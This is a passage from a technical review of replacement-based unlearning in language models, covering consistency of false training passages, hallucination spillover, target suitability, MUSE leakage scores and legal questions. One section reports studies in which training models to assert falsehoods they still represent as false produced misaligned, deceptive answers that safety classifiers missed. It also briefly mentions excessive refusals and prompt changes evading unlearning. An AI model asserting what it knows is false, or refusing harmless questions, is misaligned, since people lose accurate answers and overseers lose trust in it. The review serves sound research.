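The profile serves the same purpose as the universe context in synthetic document finetuning. The check can confirm that a passage names Beijing, but not that the passage leaves out an anecdote about a childhood in Maine. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that keeping open-ended text consistent remains a major problem.

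The average gradient similarity rose to 0.694, with almost no negative pairs, so by the formula above a batch of 16 would keep about 84 per cent of its signal. There were even fewer negative pairs than among the true passages, which presumably don't contradict each other either. So the test probably also measures how alike the passages are in content and wording, and 500 passages written from one short profile are likely to be very alike.

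### How much consistency helps

Ye and colleagues then trained Llama on mixtures of planned and unplanned passages. They don't give the retain costs, but these follow from the model's scores before unlearning. The last column is the score on TriviaQA, a test of general factual questions:

| Share of consistent passages | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Retain cost | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
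| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.441 |

Full consistency improves forgetting. Accuracy on the target falls from 0.488 to 0.376, while accuracy on the facts to keep is about the same as with no consistent passages. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few conflicting passages undermine forgetting, because it hardly improves until the last 10 per cent are gone.

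Removing the last conflicting passages seems to act more like stronger training than cleaner training. Most of the improvement occurs by 90 per cent. Removing the rest makes the model forget another 0.133 of the target, but it also loses another 0.068 of what it should keep, and its TriviaQA score drops.

Even with full consistency, the damage is 0.65, about twice NPO's 0.33, so contradictions between passages explain only part of it. How much they explain is uncertain, because the 0 per cent run and the run in the first table used the same kind of passages, yet their damage was 0.80 and 1.30, a gap more than three times the improvement from consistency. The mixtures share one set of training settings and one random seed, so small differences between rows mean little.

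AltPO is further evidence against contradiction as the main cause. By design, it trains the model on several incompatible answers to each question, yet it damages the model least of the three methods that teach falsehoods. AltPO also differs from the other two in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contradiction.

A consistent biography still contradicts what the model already knows, and this may account for much of the remaining damage. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) taught 2,000 facts to GPT-2, then 1,000 compatible ones, and it still recalled about 93 per cent of the first set. When the new facts instead contradicted some of what it knew, its accuracy on unrelated facts fell below 60 per cent, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Restricting the changes to rarely used parts of the network did not prevent this. The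 pattern also appeared in a 6-billion-parameter model, but both models are old and the facts were single sentences.

Experiments on small models trained from scratch help explain why consistent falsehoods should be easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gave such models mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59 per cent of the probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 49 per cent. The models generally had no bias toward truth when the falsehoods were as regular as the correct solutions, although one other false rule did not fit this pattern.

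### Hallucination on unrelated questions

Ye and colleagues call their second problem hallucination spillover. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Just as refusal training can make a model decline harmless questions, they argue, training on falsehoods can teach it to fabricate in general. They tested this with HaluEval, and report the share of results without hallucination:

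| Training | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusals | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| Preference for refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Preference for false passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| False passages only | 0.382 | 0.706 |

Suppression changed the scores only slightly, while every method that taught falsehoods lowered them, in most cases by a lot. Llama's high scores after refusal training are misleading, because a model that declines to answer can't hallucinate. Ye and colleagues suggest that excessive refusals gave Llama an advantage.

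They also divide the drop in this score by the amount forgotten to get a hallucination cost. On Llama, this is 0.11 for gradient ascent, 0.40 for AltPO and 1.09 for false passages. The published figure for false passages is 1.235, which does not match the accuracies in their tables, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

What the scores measure is less clear. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) mainly tested whether a model can recognise a hallucination in a given text, not whether it produces one. In one part of the benchmark, human annotators found hallucinations in 977 of 5,000 ChatGPT responses. A model that always answered "yes" would score 19.5 per cent on that part, and one that always answered "no" would score 80.5. In the original tests, Llama 2 scored 20.5 per cent and an early OpenAI model scored 80.4.

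Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on false passages about a person answered "yes" to every yes/no question about that person. If this tendency extends to other questions, it could lower a recognition score even if the model invents nothing. Ye and colleagues don't explain how they scored their results, but their remark about refusals suggests that the models wrote their own answers, in which case this objection would not apply.

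### A habit or general damage

Ye and colleagues distinguish spillover from ordinary forgetting, but their formal definition does not. It counts spillover whenever the probability of a wrong answer on an unrelated subject goes up:

$$P\big(f_{\text{after}}(q) \neq a^*\big) > P\big(f_{\text{before}}(q) \neq a^*\big)$$

Here f(q) is the model's answer to question q, and a\* is the correct answer. This definition would cover a model that has lost a fact and guesses, but also a model that has lost nothing and has learned to make up answers.

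One way to separate the two is to divide the drop in HaluEval score by the accuracy lost on the facts to keep. Across the two models, this ratio is between 0.14 and 0.40 for suppression and between 0.48 and 1.07 for the methods that teach falsehoods. In Mistral, gradient ascent and false passages reduced accuracy on the facts to keep by almost the same amount (0.241 and 0.235), but the false passages lowered the HaluEval score by more than twice as much. The kind of damage that suppression causes is therefore not enough to explain the results.

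However, preference training on refusals, which contained no invented facts, has a ratio of 0.74 on Mistral and left the model with almost the same HaluEval score as training on false passages did. So the habit of fabricating is a better explanation for Llama than for Mistral.

Jin and colleagues warned in 2024 that rewarding a model for invented descriptions would encourage hallucination. When they trained all of Llama 3's weights this way, its TriviaQA score fell from 53.5 to 25.8, while its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 65.7 to 64.1. But NPO, which teaches no falsehoods, also lowered the TriviaQA score, to 41.2. In the smaller Phi-3 model, preference training on false descriptions halved knowledge of the target and left the TriviaQA score at 15.1, although that score was already low before the training.

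*Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* reports that unlearning can remove harmless knowledge that standard benchmarks do not cover, so the steady MMLU scores do not rule out general damage.

Learning new information can also make a model hallucinate. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts first reached 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left those out, accuracy stayed level. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites three earlier studies with similar results. A false biography is also new to the model, so some of the spillover may occur because the biography is new rather than because it is false.

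The missing control is a model trained on the same number of passages containing new but true facts. If its HaluEval score fell as much as that of a model trained on falsehoods, there would be little reason to think the falsehoods had taught a habit of fabrication. Ye and colleagues also did not run HaluEval on a model trained on their consistent passages, so their work does not show whether removing contradictions reduces fabrication.

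### Falsehoods that a model does not believe

The best evidence for a learned habit comes from a study of ordinary fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained Qwen3.6 27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked unrelated questions and counted the answers that a grader judged misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or otherwise contrary to how the model should behave.

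After training on wrong mathematics, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. General abilities changed little, apart from a modest drop on MMLU after some of the trivia training, so the misalignment is hard to attribute to general damage to the models. The trained models gave wrong answers when writing freely, but still assigned higher probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

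A second experiment is closer to unlearning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model to give a false outcome for each of 12 recent events it knew about. They generated one set of training answers by instructing the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and another by describing a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training.

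Both sets led the model to state the false outcome, but the set based on a coherent world caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the other set, misalignment was greater the more strongly the model's activations still favoured the truth (correlation 0.96, excluding one outlying fact). They conclude that the harm comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false.

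Counterfactual tuning can easily produce this state, because training on a new answer often leaves the old one in place. The result gives developers a reason to write consistent accounts, which Ye and colleagues did not test. But the two sets differ in more than coherence, since the instruction to hide the truth may have affected the wording of the answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, using only question-answer pairs. They did not test synthetic documents or preference training, so the finding may not carry over to AltPO.

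Checking the training data for harmful content would not have revealed the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false dataset, compared with at least 76 per cent of overtly bad medical or financial advice. A method that examines the model's activations on the data detected the falsehoods but could not predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

Training a model to fully accept one falsehood may also change how it processes others. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly words about falsity appear in a model's internal activity when it reads a claim. The original model scored 0.534 on false claims and 0.007 on true ones. After training on documents about one false claim, it scored 0.006 on that claim and 0.324 on other false claims. The falsity signal for those other claims was still present, but about 40 per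 cent weaker.

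## Which knowledge suits replacement

The Harry Potter novels were a convenient target in one way and a difficult one in another. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the books' distinctive names and expressions may have helped their method. But Harry Potter also appears so often in training data that even a slight hint in a prompt can set off a series of related completions. The weaknesses of replacement methods suggest five conditions for a suitable target:

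- It has distinctive names, so a program can find the words to change.
- The names have natural substitutes, as one boy's name can stand in for another.
- Few other facts depend on it.
- Little text outside the forget set mentions it.
- Nobody comes to harm by believing the replacement.

### Names and substitutes

Eldan and Russinovich say their method might not work on non-fiction or textbooks, because these texts contain fewer unique terms and often convey ideas or cultural perspectives that a list of names can't capture.

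Gaussian elimination is the standard way to solve a set of linear equations. A dictionary could change the method's name, but a textbook passage would still read "subtract twice the first row from the", and the original model would still predict "second" as the next word. Training on that label would teach the method again.

A dangerous procedure has the same problem, because it consists mostly of steps. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* changes the supposed writer instead of the names. The original model reads each passage with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert, then with one that presents a novice. The target for the next token x is

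$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where η sets the strength of the change. Suppose the model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and an everyday word 0.2. With the expert introduction these become 0.8 and 0.1, and with the novice one 0.1 and 0.5. If η = 1 and these are the only two candidates, the technical term ends with 7 per cent of the probability.

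On four-option tests of hazardous knowledge, this training lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 71.3 to 32.2 per cent in biology and from 46.7 to 27.2 per cent in cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by only 2.1 points. Knowledge without distinctive names can therefore still have a natural substitute. However, other researchers found that some prompt changes could get around this method.

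### Links and mentions elsewhere

Liu and colleagues left celebrities and former US presidents out of their dataset because facts about them are linked to so many other facts. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* adds that these facts appear in many documents, so removing them without damaging the model would be impractical. Facts with many links usually also appear in many documents, so it is hard to tell which property makes them difficult to remove.

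Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, isolated the effect of repetition. They trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, one group of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn details such as people's employers, using questions and answers. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 per cent for both common and rare biographies. But when the model had to complete a biography instead, it remained about 20 points more accurate on the common ones.

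A similar pattern appeared with real facts in OLMo 7B, whose training data are public. The facts included capital cities and book authors, and the common ones occurred in the training data at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. In some cases the model stopped giving the right answer to questions about common facts, but its score for recognising that answer as true never fell below 99 per cent.

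Krishnan and colleagues tested gradient ascent, a variant of NPO, and training on refusals, but they did not test false answers. The refusal results are the most relevant here because refusal training, like replacement, adds a new answer without penalising the old one. After refusal training, the small models still completed both common and rare biographies with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares knowledge added by fine-tuning with knowledge from the original training in two models that handle both images and text. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass of unlearning, while the original knowledge faded much more slowly. The paper attributes the difference to links with other knowledge, but the fine-tuned facts were also more recent, which may have made them easier to remove.

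These results are a reason for caution about TOFU, whose invented authors meet all five conditions. They have distinctive names, obvious substitutes, and few links to other facts. They are not mentioned outside the benchmark, and a false biography of them could not harm any reader. A method that works on them may therefore do much worse on a real person.

### Six kinds of knowledge

The table applies the conditions to six possible targets. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

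| | Distinctive names | Natural substitutes | Few links | Few outside mentions | Harmless if believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fictional universe | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Obscure person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Celebrity | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| News archive | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Textbook method | No | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous procedure | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

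A famous fictional universe suits replacement poorly, mainly because so many other texts discuss it. Its facts depend heavily on one another, but few facts about the real world depend on them. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) uses Harry Potter to show how hard it is to unlearn something so common in training data. When asked in Russian who Dumbledore was, the unlearned model replied that he was a character in J.K. Rowling's series. Lynch and colleagues had found little familiarity with the series in Russian, but they tested with unfinished sentences instead of direct questions. A little-known fantasy novel would be a better target than Harry Potter, and probably the best of any real text.

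The only problem with replacing knowledge about an obscure person is that a false statement can harm them if they are living, even if few people ask. Averaging over 20 names largely avoids this, since the model then tends to say that it has no information. Celebrities face the same risk, and links and outside mentions also make knowledge about them difficult to remove.

A news archive is less suited to replacement than one might expect from its many names. One of Lee and colleagues' questions asks which post the Scottish politician Stuart McDonald received. His name is easy to find, but it also appears in articles the model should remember, and other outlets will have reported the appointment. A replacement answer that gave the post to someone else would also make a false claim about a living politician.

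A textbook method fails every condition for replacement. Its steps use ordinary words, other methods build on it, many books explain it, and a student who believes a false version will get wrong answers. A dangerous procedure has some of the same problems. A novice's version of it could serve as the replacement, but much of the chemistry or biology behind the procedure appears elsewhere, and a false step could injure someone. The one attempt to strengthen a model's ignorance with false biology documents barely helped.

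### Books and news on MUSE

MUSE covers two of these cases, the books and the news, where Lee and colleagues tested subtraction without name substitution. The table adds their privacy scores and a version of NPO that also keeps predictions on retained text close to the original model's. The first three columns measure word overlap from 0 to 100:

| | Exact text to forget | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | Privacy leakage |
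|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 |
| Books, subtraction | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5 |
| Books, NPO | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 |
| Books, retrained model | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0 |
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| News, subtraction | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 109.6 |
| News, NPO | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
| News, retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |

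Privacy leakage measures whether an attacker can tell which texts were in the forget set. The attack looks at how improbable the model finds the least likely tokens of a text, and tries to separate the forget set from similar texts that the model never saw. If A is the attack's AUC, then

$$\text{leakage} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}{A_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Lee and colleagues aimed for a leakage score between −5 and 5. A large negative score means the model still assigns too high a probability to the forget set, and a large positive one means it assigns the forget set a lower probability than text it has never seen. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so a leakage score of 109.6 implies an AUC of about 0.985. An attacker could identify the removed articles almost perfectly because the model assigns them such low probability. Lee and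 colleagues' table labels this result as too little unlearning, but by their definition it is too much.

The dates of the news articles probably explain little of the leakage figures, because Lee and colleagues divided the articles at random and the attack did no better than chance on the retrained model. *GUARD* (2025) repeats the news scores and cites advice to interpret the leakage figures cautiously because news depends on its date.

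For the books, subtraction may not have removed any facts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its score, 48.6 to 62.8, includes the score before unlearning. Lee and colleagues set α to 256, compared with 4 for the news. Further training on the novels probably changed the model's answers to questions very little, so even a huge α had little effect.

Newer methods cause more forgetting on this benchmark. On the books, *SAUL* (2026) reports scores of 0 for exact text, 0.8 for facts to forget and 48.3 for facts to keep, with a leakage of −16.7. Its method caused more forgetting than retraining did in 2024 and preserved less knowledge than subtraction did, although the experiments used different base models. On the news, *GROM* (2026) reports a leakage of −3.8, which is within Lee and colleagues' target range.

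### Wording and facts

For the books, subtraction removed far more of the wording than of the facts. The two tests overlap somewhat, because every answer in the facts test had to appear word for word in the source. For example, the answer to a question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son is "There's more in the frying pan", which is both a quotation and a fact.

A later comparison suggests that the wording may survive too. Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIATE*, tested the Harry Potter recipe against other methods, including their own, which trains the model to give certain target words zero probability. Their measure of exact text adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to each true next token in a document:

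| | Trivia, four options | Trivia, two options | Exact text | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 37.6% | 62.1% | 2,560 | 46.4% | 4.02 |
| Harry Potter recipe | 33.9% | 56.3% | 2,161 | 43.1% | 3.59 |
| NPO | 30.7% | 60.2% | 2,287 | 44.9% | 2.97 |
| *OBLIVIATE* | 25.8% | 49.6% | 7 | 45.6% | 4.11 |

The recipe lowered the exact-text score by only 16 per cent. This doesn't contradict MUSE, which lets the model continue a passage by itself, so one early departure from the novel can change everything after it. Xu and colleagues' measure gives the model the true preceding text for each token it predicts. Much of the remaining score must also come from ordinary grammar, which a retrained model would predict just as well. A score of 7 is therefore suspiciously low, because it means the model can barely predict English in passages from Harry Potter, even though its general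 fluency is intact.

Whether it matters more to remove the wording or the facts depends on who wants the removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that US copyright protects original expression but not the facts or ideas in a work. On that basis, a publisher can object if a model recites a chapter of a Harry Potter book, but not if it gives the name of Harry's owl.

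Removing exact sentences may not be enough to avoid copyright infringement. Courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to the original, and they have no formula for deciding. If a model retold Rowling's plot scene by scene with Jon at Mystic Academy, the retelling might still infringe despite the changed names. Retraining gives no guarantee either. Bogen and colleagues describe an image model trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse that can still draw something very like him, because its training data included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. A low word-overlap score is therefore useful evidence in a copyright dispute, but not conclusive.

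A privacy request usually concerns facts. Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their address gains nothing if it gives the address in different words.

Some people make privacy requests because they never agreed to the use of their data, and changing what a model says about them may not resolve that objection. The GDPR's Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but lawyers and researchers still disagree about how it applies to trained models. Bogen and colleagues classify further training that steers a model away from certain outputs as suppression, not removal, and replacement is training of this kind. Suppression has sometimes satisfied a court, as in 2019, when the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results within the EU but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

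### The costs of preparation

Training the reinforced model roughly doubles the amount of training, but the total still takes little compute. Eldan and Russinovich's settings imply about 140 steps for the reinforced model (three passes through the forget set at about 47 steps each) and about 150 for the unlearning itself.

Writing the dictionary also takes a capable language model, but it need not take long. In Xu and colleagues' *OBLIVIATE* experiments, GPT-4o picked out the target words in 400 technical documents in about 26 seconds, while the whole unlearning process took 991 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may miss expressions whose meaning depends subtly on context. A developer also can't assume that the model writing the dictionary already knows the material, the way GPT-4 knew Harry Potter.

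The false answers that Mekala and colleagues use need no dictionary, but someone has to check that they don't reveal the truth, contradict one another or accuse a real person of something. Even Ye and colleagues' automatic check against a planned biography could miss a stray anecdote. The number of possible contradictions grows quickly with the number of facts, so checking is likely to be the largest task for any topic much bigger than one person's life.

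Private data pose a further problem, because a developer who uses an outside model to prepare the replacement has to send it the information that someone wants deleted. Liu and colleagues' invented biographies worked almost as well as the real pages, so a developer can avoid this problem by training without the person's real details.
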